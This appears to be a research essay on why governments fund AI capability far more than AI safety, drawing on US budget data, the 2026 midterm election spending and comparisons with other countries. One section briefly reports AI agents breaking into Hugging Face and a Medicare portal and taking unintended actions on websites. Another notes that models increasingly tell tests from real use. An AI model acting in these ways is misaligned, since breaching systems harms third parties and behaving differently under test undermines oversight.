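Most Americans tell pollsters they favor AI safety. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, a 2025 survey by Gallup and SCSP, found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of adults worried the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried it would go too far.

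These polls measure support for rules. People who want companies to follow safety rules might also want to fund research, but they might reasonably think the companies should pay for it.

Public concern about AI safety appears much lower when people choose their own priorities. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 about 1% or fewer named technology. Even that figure overstates how many votes AI safety could change, because some of those people were worried about social media or their jobs, and many would have voted for the same party anyway.

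In a House race with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people. That could decide a very close race, but most House races aren't close. A legislator can therefore agree with the 80%, do nothing about CAISI's budget and lose almost no votes.

AI became more prominent in 2026, but the publication Transformer judged in its analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, such as those on data centers.

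### Election spending for and against AI regulation

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, received much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) says the industry groups aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them.

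The other network, Public First, supports regulation. ARI's president, Brad Carson, helped found it. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February, so the pro-safety side of the campaign also depended heavily on an AI company.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, tracked the two networks' spending. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes that analysis and reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, enough to run CAISI for five years. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI regulation bill. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in June.

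Other legislators might take Bores's defeat as a warning, whether or not the spending caused it. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," which may also be true.

The industry network was more cautious in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, while reporting $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

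Those races went badly for the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost even without AI money in their races. The results are better evidence that the industry couldn't buy victories in a bad year for Republicans than that voters punished candidates for opposing AI rules.

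### What the candidates promised

Neither side's spending was about research budgets. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). A new member of Congress could keep promises on all of these issues without increasing CAISI's funding.

The requests after the election were similar. On November 5, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wanted the new majority to set safety standards and pay more attention to consumer protection.

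Regulation could still lead to funding. If Congress required the government to test every advanced model before release, an agency would need staff to run the tests. Companies waiting for approval would have a strong reason to complain about delays, which would make them a constituency for the testing budget, much as exporters have a reason to want enough officials to process their licenses. But they would want fast tests and might care little about basic alignment research.

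### Whether the 2026 incidents moved any money

Advocates often expect a frightening incident to create a constituency for safety research. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. In September, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

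If these incidents had moved an appropriation, it should show in CAISI's budget. The timing is mostly wrong for that:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | CAISI's funding |
|---|---|---|
| January | FY2026 agreement | Up to $10 million |
| April | President's FY2027 request | $27 million requested |
| Before July | House appropriators' FY2027 bill and report | Up to $15 million proposed |
| July | Break-in at Hugging Face | No decision |
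| September | Stopgap law | About $10 million a year |
| November | Senate appropriators' FY2027 bill | No figure in the summary |

The president and the House appropriators proposed their increases before the July break-in. (The House funding bill has a lower bill number than H.R. 9363, which the Science Committee approved in June, so it must have been introduced earlier.) The first funding law after the break-in left CAISI's budget unchanged. As of early December, no appropriations law had increased it in response to the incidents.

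This is a weak test so far, because that law was a stopgap and negotiators haven't settled the final FY2027 figures. If CAISI ends up with much more than the House's $15 million, plausible reasons will include the incidents and the administration's request for $27 million.

A larger CAISI also might not have prevented the break-in, which happened during a company's own evaluation. People can easily trace the incident to OpenAI, and California sued the company in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. Blaming Congress for funding too little testing takes several more steps of reasoning.

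Evidence from natural disasters suggests that most incidents lead to little spending on prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending rose with the damage a county had suffered, while preparedness spending showed no significant response. Very prominent disasters can be exceptions. The government invested heavily in airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The agent incidents were much less destructive than either.

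Even after Katrina, public attention to flood protection didn't last long. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real decline was probably smaller. An earlier project shows what can happen when interest fades. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government planned to finish new flood defenses for the city by 1978, but they were still incomplete when Katrina hit 27 years after that deadline.

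## Testing other explanations

A weak constituency helps explain why so few people fought for CAISI's funding. That weakness matters less if legislators had good reasons to withhold it, for example if researchers couldn't have used the money or companies were already paying for the same work. Legislators may also have been reacting to something else, such as a party dispute over the word "safety" or pressure to cut science spending in general.

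### Whether researchers could use more money

Safety research needs skilled people more than buildings, and the field is small. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other nontechnical work, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. If Congress gave the field $1 billion next year, much of it might go to higher salaries and weak projects. NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in FY2025, which fits this explanation, although a hiring freeze probably contributed.

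The count is rough. A reader who works at a Cambridge research center objected that it included the equivalent of 25 full-time staff there, when perhaps only a quarter of them work on governing the most advanced AI. Another reader pointed to a large social-science literature on AI policy.

If the AI safety field had no room to grow, grant programs would struggle to find good projects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had many to choose from when it ran the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and foundations. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from a total of £27 million.

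The roughly 700 early rejections are weak evidence, because many of those proposals may have been poor. The 41 finalists who lost are more informative. At the average grant of £450,000, funding all of them would have cost about £18 million, or roughly $25 million. AISI didn't say how many it turned down for lack of money, so some of the 41 may not have deserved a grant either. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar program that year unlikely.

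Junior researchers don't seem to be scarce. Training fellowships in AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Senior researchers who can supervise them are harder to find, which limits how fast the field can grow. But the field grew 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, from about 400 people to 1,100, so its capacity depends partly on earlier funding.

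Limited capacity is a good reason not to spend $1 billion at once, but it hardly justifies keeping CAISI at $10 million for three years, since the evidence suggests that researchers could have used tens of millions more.

### What companies already pay

A taxpayer might reasonably ask why the public should pay for safety research at all, because AI companies understand their own systems best and lose customers when those systems fail.

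Outsiders can't tell how much the companies spend on safety. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million (about $7.5 million), but that was a contribution to outside research, not its own safety budget. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Those frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks, so they are weak evidence of what it spends.

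If each of the 600 technical researchers cost $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the whole field, including universities and nonprofits, would cost $300 million plus computing. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Even if researchers cost three times as much, safety research would come to less than 1% of that. Companies have since announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investments, Bengio and colleagues report.

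A small share could still be enough if market incentives worked well. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider and the firms can each pay for safety data, meaning examples that train the model to avoid harmful mistakes. Accidents hurt only the firms, through fines or lost reputation. The provider benefits from safety indirectly, because firms will pay more for access to a safer model. With the AI model in use, a firm's cost per unit of output is

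cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data fits the firm's task.

Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Each firm adds its own data until the total reaches a target. If the target is 100 and the provider's data is worth 60 to a firm, the firm adds 40. If the provider's contribution rises to 80, the firm adds only 20 and its customers are no safer.

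The provider tends to collect too little data in this situation because it pays for the data but shares the gains with the firms. If it charges a subscription and gets half the gain from each deal, and ρ is one-half, it collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This causes waste more than danger, since every firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once.

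Safety can fall short when the firms add none of their own and rely on the provider. If the provider has little bargaining power and the firms don't compete very hard, the provider may stop well below the level of safety that would maximize the industry's profit.

Judging by Tsoy's model, public money for preventing ordinary mistakes, such as bad advice from a chatbot, might just replace company money. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where companies' incentives to prevent harm are probably weakest. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people a disaster harms, and most of those people may never have been its customers.

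Private funding also does not readily explain why Congress prefers capability. CSIS puts federal nondefense spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in FY2025, or 3% of private AI investment the year before. If legislators avoided paying for what companies already fund, they should have cut capability research first.

CSIS defends the public spending by arguing that companies neglect early research whose benefits spill over to others. Its examples of such research include interpretability, so the same argument supports public money for at least some safety research.

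Donations can't fully replace that money either. Safety groups depend heavily on AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that other major donors also have much of their wealth in AI. A crash in AI valuations could therefore reduce many donors' wealth at once.

### Doubts about the risk or the research

Some legislators may have considered the case for safety research and found it weak, either because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely or because they doubt the research would prevent one. Bengio and colleagues give that last doubt some support. They report that testing models before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A larger testing center might then produce reassuring results that are poor evidence of how models behave after release.

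But that is also a reason to fund research on better tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma," in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. This is less of a problem for research than for regulation, because a failed project is easier to abandon than a law.

A legislator also needs only a little concern about AI risk to justify the spending. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. An extra $17 million for CAISI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that disaster by 0.017 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,900. A legislator could still refuse on the grounds that the money would have no effect.

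If doubt were the main obstacle, members should say so when the subject comes up, and funding should rise as evidence accumulates. At the House Science Committee's meeting in June, the committee's leaders from both parties wanted more money for CAISI than the bill provided. They may not be typical, because members interested in technology tend to join that committee, and the committee doesn't write the funding bills.

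Congress seems to have responded weakly to evidence of AI risk so far. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The following January, Congress kept CAISI's funding at $10 million. Appropriators may have found the evidence unpersuasive or paid no attention to it, and we have no survey of their views that would settle which.

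According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report in October on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. If the report finds serious risks and legislators still don't increase safety funding, doubt about the risk will be a less convincing explanation.

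### Safety as a partisan label

Because the Trump administration linked AI safety with censorship, Republicans might have starved the center as a Democratic project.

CAISI's budget doesn't show a partisan divide. The center received $10 million from a divided Congress under President Biden, and about the same in each of the next two years from a Republican Congress under President Trump. Trump and Republican appropriators proposed the increases for FY2027. A Republican also introduced the bill to put the center into law, as Roll Call reported, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously.

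The House appropriators' vote was much closer, at 32 to 28, according to the University of Washington. But the bill they adopted funds NIST as part of $77 billion of spending that also covers the FBI and weather satellites, so we can infer almost nothing from the vote about what members thought of CAISI.

Partisanship may have affected the center's work more than its budget. The $5 million for evaluations that also promote free speech would take almost a third of the requested increase, and some of that money might otherwise have paid for tests of dangerous behavior. CAISI might also have grown faster if nobody had connected it with censorship. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a sharp budget increase soon afterwards would be better evidence for the partisan explanation than any available now.

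### Cuts to civilian science

CAISI may simply have started at a bad time, just as the government was trying to spend less on research. For FY2027 the administration requested $4.0 billion for NSF, $4.8 billion less than it received for FY2026. House Science Committee staff report that NSF expected to fund 7% of proposals at that level, down from 18%. Alignment researchers would then face far more competition for grants, especially without a program of their own.

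Congress has resisted most of these cuts. The Senate bill would give NSF $8.8 billion, slightly more than it has now. The Senate proposes modest increases for NSF and NASA science, while the House would cut them by 20% and 17%, respectively (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). House appropriators would also give NIST about $160 million less than in FY2026 (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*, 2026). CAISI's proposed increase is an exception to these cuts, but it might have been larger if NIST's budget had been growing.

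Even where the cuts are real, they are uneven. Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025) reported that in July 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting NSF by $2.1 billion while giving the export-control bureau $112 million more. A year later, the president's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so AI would take a larger share of a shrinking total.

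Austerity can therefore preserve a funding gap between capability and safety, but it can't create one unless legislatures cut safety funding more deeply. It helps explain why CAISI's budget stopped growing, but not why it started at only $10 million.

### The president's priorities

The gap could also begin with the president's budget request. Agencies know far more about their programs than legislators do, so Congress might accept the president's priorities and change only the details. A simple way to check is to measure how far Congress moved from the previous year's funding toward the request:

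share followed = (Congress's figure − previous year) ÷ (request − previous year)

A result of 100% means that Congress granted the request in full, and 0% means that it kept the old figure.

| Decision | Previous year | Request | Congress's figure | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, FY2026 law | $9.06 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | 6% |
| NSF, FY2027 House bill | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | 37% |
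| NSF, FY2027 Senate bill | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $8.8 billion | about 0% |
| Export-control bureau, FY2026 law | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | 39% |
| CAISI, FY2027 House report | $10 million | $27 million | $15 million | 29% |
| Energy Department AI office, FY2027 House bill | none | $1.2 billion | none | 0% |

These are only a few decisions, but none of them comes close to 100%. In the especially clear case of the FY2026 NSF budget, the president asked for a 55.8% cut and Senate appropriators proposed a 0.67% cut, according to Axios' *FBI headquarters dispute holds up the Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025). Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the subcommittee, described the bill as close to normal for his committee.

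The president may still have a large effect on funding for a program as small as CAISI. Congress didn't propose any increase for it until the administration asked for one. A program with few defenders in Congress may need a request from the president before anyone considers giving it more money.

The executive branch also has a lot of influence after Congress has voted. It chose how to distribute the Genesis Mission's awards, and a proposed rule would let political appointees decide which research grants to fund, Kovac reports. In April President Trump dismissed all 22 sitting members of the board that oversees NSF. Lawmakers have asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants the administration was holding up. An administration can therefore move research money toward or away from safety without changing the totals Congress set.

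### The case that the imbalance is justified

Legislators may spend more on capability because it does more good. Better AI could speed up medical research, make workers more productive and lower the cost of many services. Delaying those benefits also harms people, particularly those waiting for a treatment. CSIS adds that companies build on the knowledge public research produces, so a fairly small federal budget can lead to much larger private investment.

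Capability can also improve safety. A stronger model can find more flaws in software or help monitor other models, and safety researchers need large computers to study advanced systems. If they got even 1% of the time on the $1.2 billion of supercomputers the administration wants, that time would be worth about $12 million, more than CAISI's whole budget. But they would have to be given the time, and a supercomputer used only for fusion research does little to make AI safer.

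A simple model shows what someone has to believe to defend the present ratio. Suppose each kind of research has diminishing returns, so that doubling its budget always adds the same benefit. With capability spending C and safety spending S, the total benefit is

A × ln C + B × ln S

The next dollar is worth A/C if it goes to capability and B/S if it goes to safety. The best division of a fixed budget makes these equal, which happens when C/S = A/B. The civilian ratio of 28 for FY2026, which counts all of NIST's AI work as safety, is therefore right if doubling capability spending is worth 28 times as much as doubling safety spending. If it were worth only 10 times as much, the best division would give safety about $145 million instead of the actual $56 million.

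Spending 28 times as much on capability as on safety isn't absurd, given how much AI might add to the economy, but federal money causes only part of that growth. Doubling the $1.5 billion of civilian capability spending would add less than 2% to what private investors put into AI in 2024, while doubling the $56 million for safety would increase total spending on safety, perhaps $300 million a year, by almost a fifth. Federal capability research would have to be unusually productive to make up for the smaller proportional increase, as it may have been when the government funded early work on neural networks.

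Opponents of more safety spending also argue that some of it makes AI more capable. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so public money for such work might speed up the development of more dangerous systems. This is a good reason to be careful about which projects to fund, but it is less persuasive as a defense of spending more on capability, which speeds up that development more directly.

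There is a strong case for spending much more in total on capability than on safety, but a much weaker one for also spending the next $10 million on capability. The weaker case depends on estimates that Congress hasn't published and may never have made.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Almost every explanation predicts that CAISI's budget will be small, so we can't use its size to choose between them. The elections have created a case where their predictions differ. According to Hashim and Irwin, the industry network Leading the Future started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while pro-safety groups became major funders. If organized political money drives funding decisions, safety should do better in the next Congress, although it will be hard to separate the effect of that money from the effect of the change in party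 control.

| Explanation | Observation that would favor it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interest groups | Funding follows the recipients who organize and lobby hardest | Chip firms won billions; CAISI stayed flat even though large AI companies endorsed it |
| Local benefit | Safety work does better when the money goes to a legislator's own district | Universities won earmarks for trustworthy AI, but Congress also funds research it can't direct locally |
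| Security | Work with a foreign rival grows, including safety work under a security label | Export controls grew quickly; CAISI's new mission brought no increase through FY2026 |
| Missing constituency | Funding rises once a group can reward or punish legislators for it | Pro-safety groups spent heavily in 2026, but Congress hasn't settled FY2027 funding |
| Limited capacity | Grant programs can't find enough good projects | The UK fund turned down 41 finalists, though experienced supervisors are scarce |
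| Private funding | Congress also avoids capability research that companies pay for | Congress keeps funding it |
| Doubts about risk or research | Members express doubt, and funding rises with new evidence | Science Committee leaders wanted more; the views of appropriators are unknown |
| Partisan label | Funding changes when party control changes | About $10 million a year under both parties |
| Austerity | Capability and safety research shrink at similar rates | AI and export controls escaped many of the cuts |
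| President's priorities | Congress grants most of what the president requests | Congress moved between 0% and 39% of the way in the six decisions above |
| Justified imbalance | The next dollar does at least as much good in capability as in safety | No direct measurement; private investment makes it less likely |

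## Comparing legislatures in other countries

Canada, India and the European Union have all planned to spend at least 40 times as much on AI computing as on their safety bodies, although Britain divides its AI money more evenly than the United States does. This suggests that the features of Congress do not fully explain the gap between capability and safety spending, since few other legislatures combine earmarks, a separate spending ceiling for each subcommittee and a chamber where ending debate usually takes 60 votes.

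### What a legislature can change in a budget

*Assessing the power of the purse* (Wehner, 2006) scored 36 legislatures on their control of public money, using a 2003 survey. The scores combined six features, including the power to amend the budget, what happens to spending if no budget passes in time, and how freely the executive can change spending after a budget passes. The US Congress scored more than three times as high as the bottom nine, most of which follow the Westminster model of the British Parliament.

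In a Westminster system, the government usually controls a majority in the lower house, and only the government can propose spending. In the UK, the House of Commons can't authorize money the government hasn't requested, and the House of Lords can only agree, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. Its *Can MPs amend the Budget?* says that members of Parliament (MPs) can amend only the first of the tax motions that follow the Budget speech. Departments request spending in documents called estimates, which MPs may cut or reject but not increase. MPs last rejected an estimate in 1919, when they refused to pay for a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

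A small program barely appears in a British department's spending request to Parliament. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which asked for more than £15 billion for 2026–27. The request gives totals for the whole department, and the institute's planned budget is about 0.4% of the amount requested. An MP who thought the institute deserved twice as much could argue for it in a debate but couldn't move money to it.

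A British minister who wants a safety institute therefore has to persuade the prime minister and the Treasury, but doesn't have to offer anything to MPs whose constituencies gain nothing from it. The same rules help a minister who wants to spend nothing on safety, because MPs who disagree can't add the money. Funding under these rules probably depends heavily on what a few people in government want.

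### Safety's share of the money in each country

The table compares each government's funding for its main AI safety body or program with its main public funding for AI computing or industry. The last column shows the safety funding as a share of the two combined.

| Government | Safety | Capability | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million | £1,760 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | 12% |
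| Canada | C$50 million | C$2,000 million | Five years from 2024–25 | 2.4% |
| European Union | €46.5 million | €10,000 million | 2021–2027 for computing; none stated for safety | 0.5% |
| India | ₹20.46 crore | ₹4,563.36 crore | Five years from 2024 | 0.4% |

By the same method, CAISI's share of US civilian AI money was 0.6% in FY2026. The comparisons are rough because each government defines "AI" and "safety" differently, and several of the sums are planned budgets that may never be fully spent.

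**United Kingdom.** The £240 million is four years of funding at £60 million a year, which DSIT (2025) planned for the institute after £66 million in 2025–26. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this money is part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies. Some of the £2 billion may go to things that are neither capability nor safety, so the plan's ratio of safety to capability funding could be slightly higher than 12%.

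But the plan leaves out a lot of other capability spending. The country's main research funder, UKRI, committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. In June 2026 ministers added a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. IT Brief UK reports that it includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030.

The October 2026 Budget then increased funding for both safety and capability. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, without giving the years, and £60 million more for investment in British AI companies. If all of these programs are separate, and the new biosecurity and cyber projects count as capability, the totals are £360 million for safety and about £4.8 billion for capability, which makes safety's share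 7%. Some of the programs probably overlap, which would make the share higher.

The Budget also shows how much a label can change the result. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) values the whole package at more than £600 million, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) values it at more than £700 million. The Treasury listed £415 million under "AI Security," or 59% of the larger total. But £165 million of that is for a biosecurity initiative, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million is for using AI to defend computer networks. These are mainly applications of AI, like the Pentagon's biosecurity computing project. The institute's £120 million is 17% of the same total.

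**Canada.** The government's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing and C$50 million for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department. It also gave C$300 million to help companies build and adopt AI, which would make safety's share of the three amounts 2.1%. The OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) divides the C$2 billion into three parts: private investment, public supercomputers and a fund that helps companies and researchers pay for computing. The private investment part could receive up to C$700 million, 14 times the safety institute's budget, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024).

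Two years later the proportions had hardly changed. *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) covered a new national strategy in June. The Western Standard reported that the strategy included C$50 million to expand the safety institute, though it isn't clear whether this was new money or the 2024 sum announced again. If the C$50 million is part of the strategy's C$2.3 billion, safety's share is 2.2%.

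The cost of Canada's most recent commitment is harder to estimate. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) describes a promise in the November budget to help Canadian companies get access to 500 megawatts of AI computing, compared with about 300 megawatts of AI data center capacity in the country now. The government plans to use guarantees and advance purchase agreements. A guarantee might cost taxpayers nothing if startups buy all the computing they have promised to buy, but it could cost a great deal if many of them fail. As with the American chip tax credit, legislators approve this kind of support without a fixed price. It also suits a data center much better than a testing institute, which has no future sales to guarantee.

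**India.** The IndiaAI Mission budgets ₹20.46 crore (₹204.6 million, or a little over $2 million) over five years for "Safe and Trusted AI," according to the government's answer to a question in the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Computing gets 223 times as much. The safety line is 0.2% of the mission's total budget and about a fifth of the ₹102.69 crore set aside for overheads and contingencies.

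Much of India's safety budget line also funds work that would fall outside the British institute's remit. A later answer from the Rajya Sabha (2025) lists projects on reducing bias, protecting privacy, generating synthetic data and auditing algorithms. Some of these could prevent serious harm, but counting only those would make India's share even smaller.

India has been slow to spend its money for AI capability. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the mission spent ₹19 crore in its first year, and that the government cut its estimate for the second year from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the third. The three years together come to less than a fifth of the five-year total. If the safety projects had received three-fifths of their money on schedule, their share of the mission's spending would be about 0.7%.

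**European Union.** The European Commission said EU and national investment in supercomputers and "AI factories," which offer computing to startups and researchers, would total €10 billion from 2021 to 2027. In 2024 it gave its AI Office an initial €46.5 million without saying how long the money would last. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) assumed five years when comparing safety institutes. On that assumption, the office accounts for 0.6% of combined annual spending on the office and the computing projects.

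The table leaves out a €20 billion fund for larger "gigafactories" that the Commission announced in 2025, because much of the money would be private. On the safety side, the AI Office enforces EU rules for general-purpose AI models and studies their risks. The Commission pays many of the office's staff from general administrative funds, and EU research programs support some safety work without reporting a separate total. The real safety share is probably higher than 0.5%, but it would have to be several times higher to reach even Canada's.

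**Japan.** Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of an existing technology agency and draws on staff from several ministries, so its cost is hard to isolate. In November 2024 the government promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI through FY2030, or about ¥1.4 trillion a year. If the institute cost ¥5 billion a year, which would be a lot for a body that started with a few dozen people, that would equal about 0.35% of the annual support. The ¥10 trillion includes large subsidies for chip factories, so it compares better with the American figures that count the CHIPS Act than with the British ones.

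### How Britain got its institute

Britain's safety institute grew out of a program partly about capability. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to help the country build and adopt the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and to make it safe. Eleven days earlier Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times calling to slow the race to build what he called "God-like AI."

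Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and in June his government made Hogarth the taskforce's chair. Under Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models and recruited researchers from leading companies and universities. Matt Clifford, another investor, helped organize an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November, where Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government said it would keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level each year until 2030 if the institute could show that it still needed the money.

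Sunak went from a general AI program to a permanent safety institute in about seven months. The £100 million, about $125 million at the time, was more than 12 times the annual budget that Congress later gave CAISI, which the Biden administration announced in the same week. No MP had to trade a vote for it, and no organized group of voters had demanded it. A few people with access to a prime minister who wanted Britain to lead on the subject were enough.

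The institute also survived a change of party. Labour won the election of July 2024, and the following month the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The previous government had promised these projects but, according to Labour, had not budgeted for them. Labour kept the safety institute, so for a while British safety spending held up better than spending on computing. In June 2025 ministers revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million.

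In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's American counterpart.

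Britain's institute continued to support alignment research after its name changed. In July 2025 it launched its Alignment Project with £15 million and partners including Canada's safety institute, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund later grew to about £27 million, and UK AISI expects to run other academic grant programs.

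Transformer notes that the project began a week after the White House called for similar research funding. The British institute could start awarding grants from money it controlled. In the United States, the following January's spending law kept CAISI's funding at $10 million.

DSIT (2026) reported that by July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. Its budget of £60 million a year (about $80 million) is eight times CAISI's, though Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's. The institute's example makes it harder to argue that governments can't hire people to do such work. But British officials started early, and London already had many AI researchers because of Google DeepMind.

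But executive support had weakened by then. DSIT's plan cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million and held it there for four years, with the stated aim of maintaining current operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices.

The extra £120 million came in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects it to pressure on governments after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. If the Treasury spreads the money over the last three years of the plan, the institute's budget will rise to £100 million a year. Congress had to decide on a stopgap in the same period and left CAISI's funding unchanged. The timing suggests that incidents can increase safety funding faster where a finance minister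 can add the money to the next budget, but a new chancellor preparing a first Budget might have increased it anyway.

### Which explanations fit more than one country

American budget procedures can't be the main reason legislatures fund AI capability more than safety, because the imbalance is about as large in India and the European Union. The European Parliament can amend the EU's annual budget within seven-year ceilings that national governments agree on unanimously. India's parliament can cut the government's spending requests but not raise them. Despite these differences, both systems devote nearly the same share of AI funding to safety. American procedures may still explain the narrower fact that CAISI's budget stayed flat for three years.

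Executive control doesn't explain Britain's higher share by itself either. Canada has much the same budget rules, and The Logic reported that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced both the C$2 billion and the C$50 million before the government presented its budget. Trudeau's party lacked a majority and needed another party's votes to pass the budget, but ministers still chose the sums, which had a ratio of 40 to 1. Canada also had a famous advocate for AI safety in Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, so having one isn't enough. Britain's advocates worked inside the government and had a prime minister who wanted to use their ideas.

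The jobs argument seems to apply in Britain too, even though MPs can't add local projects to the budget, because ministers also like to announce them. The Treasury promised that people would feel the benefits of AI "in every postcode," and put a chip design project in Edinburgh and an AI training center in Manchester. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has named five AI Growth Zones to attract data centers, including sites in northeast England, Wales and Scotland. Legislators' power over local spending may affect who gets the projects more than whether a government wants to pay for them.

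Fear of depending on other countries, often the United States, also appears almost everywhere. Canada and Britain both use the word "sovereign" for their computing or investment programs, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Reducing that dependence is an easily understood reason to fund capability, even in a country that can't realistically hope to outspend China. A safety institute can serve the same purpose if it gives a government its own knowledge of foreign models, which may be one reason the British institute has done well.

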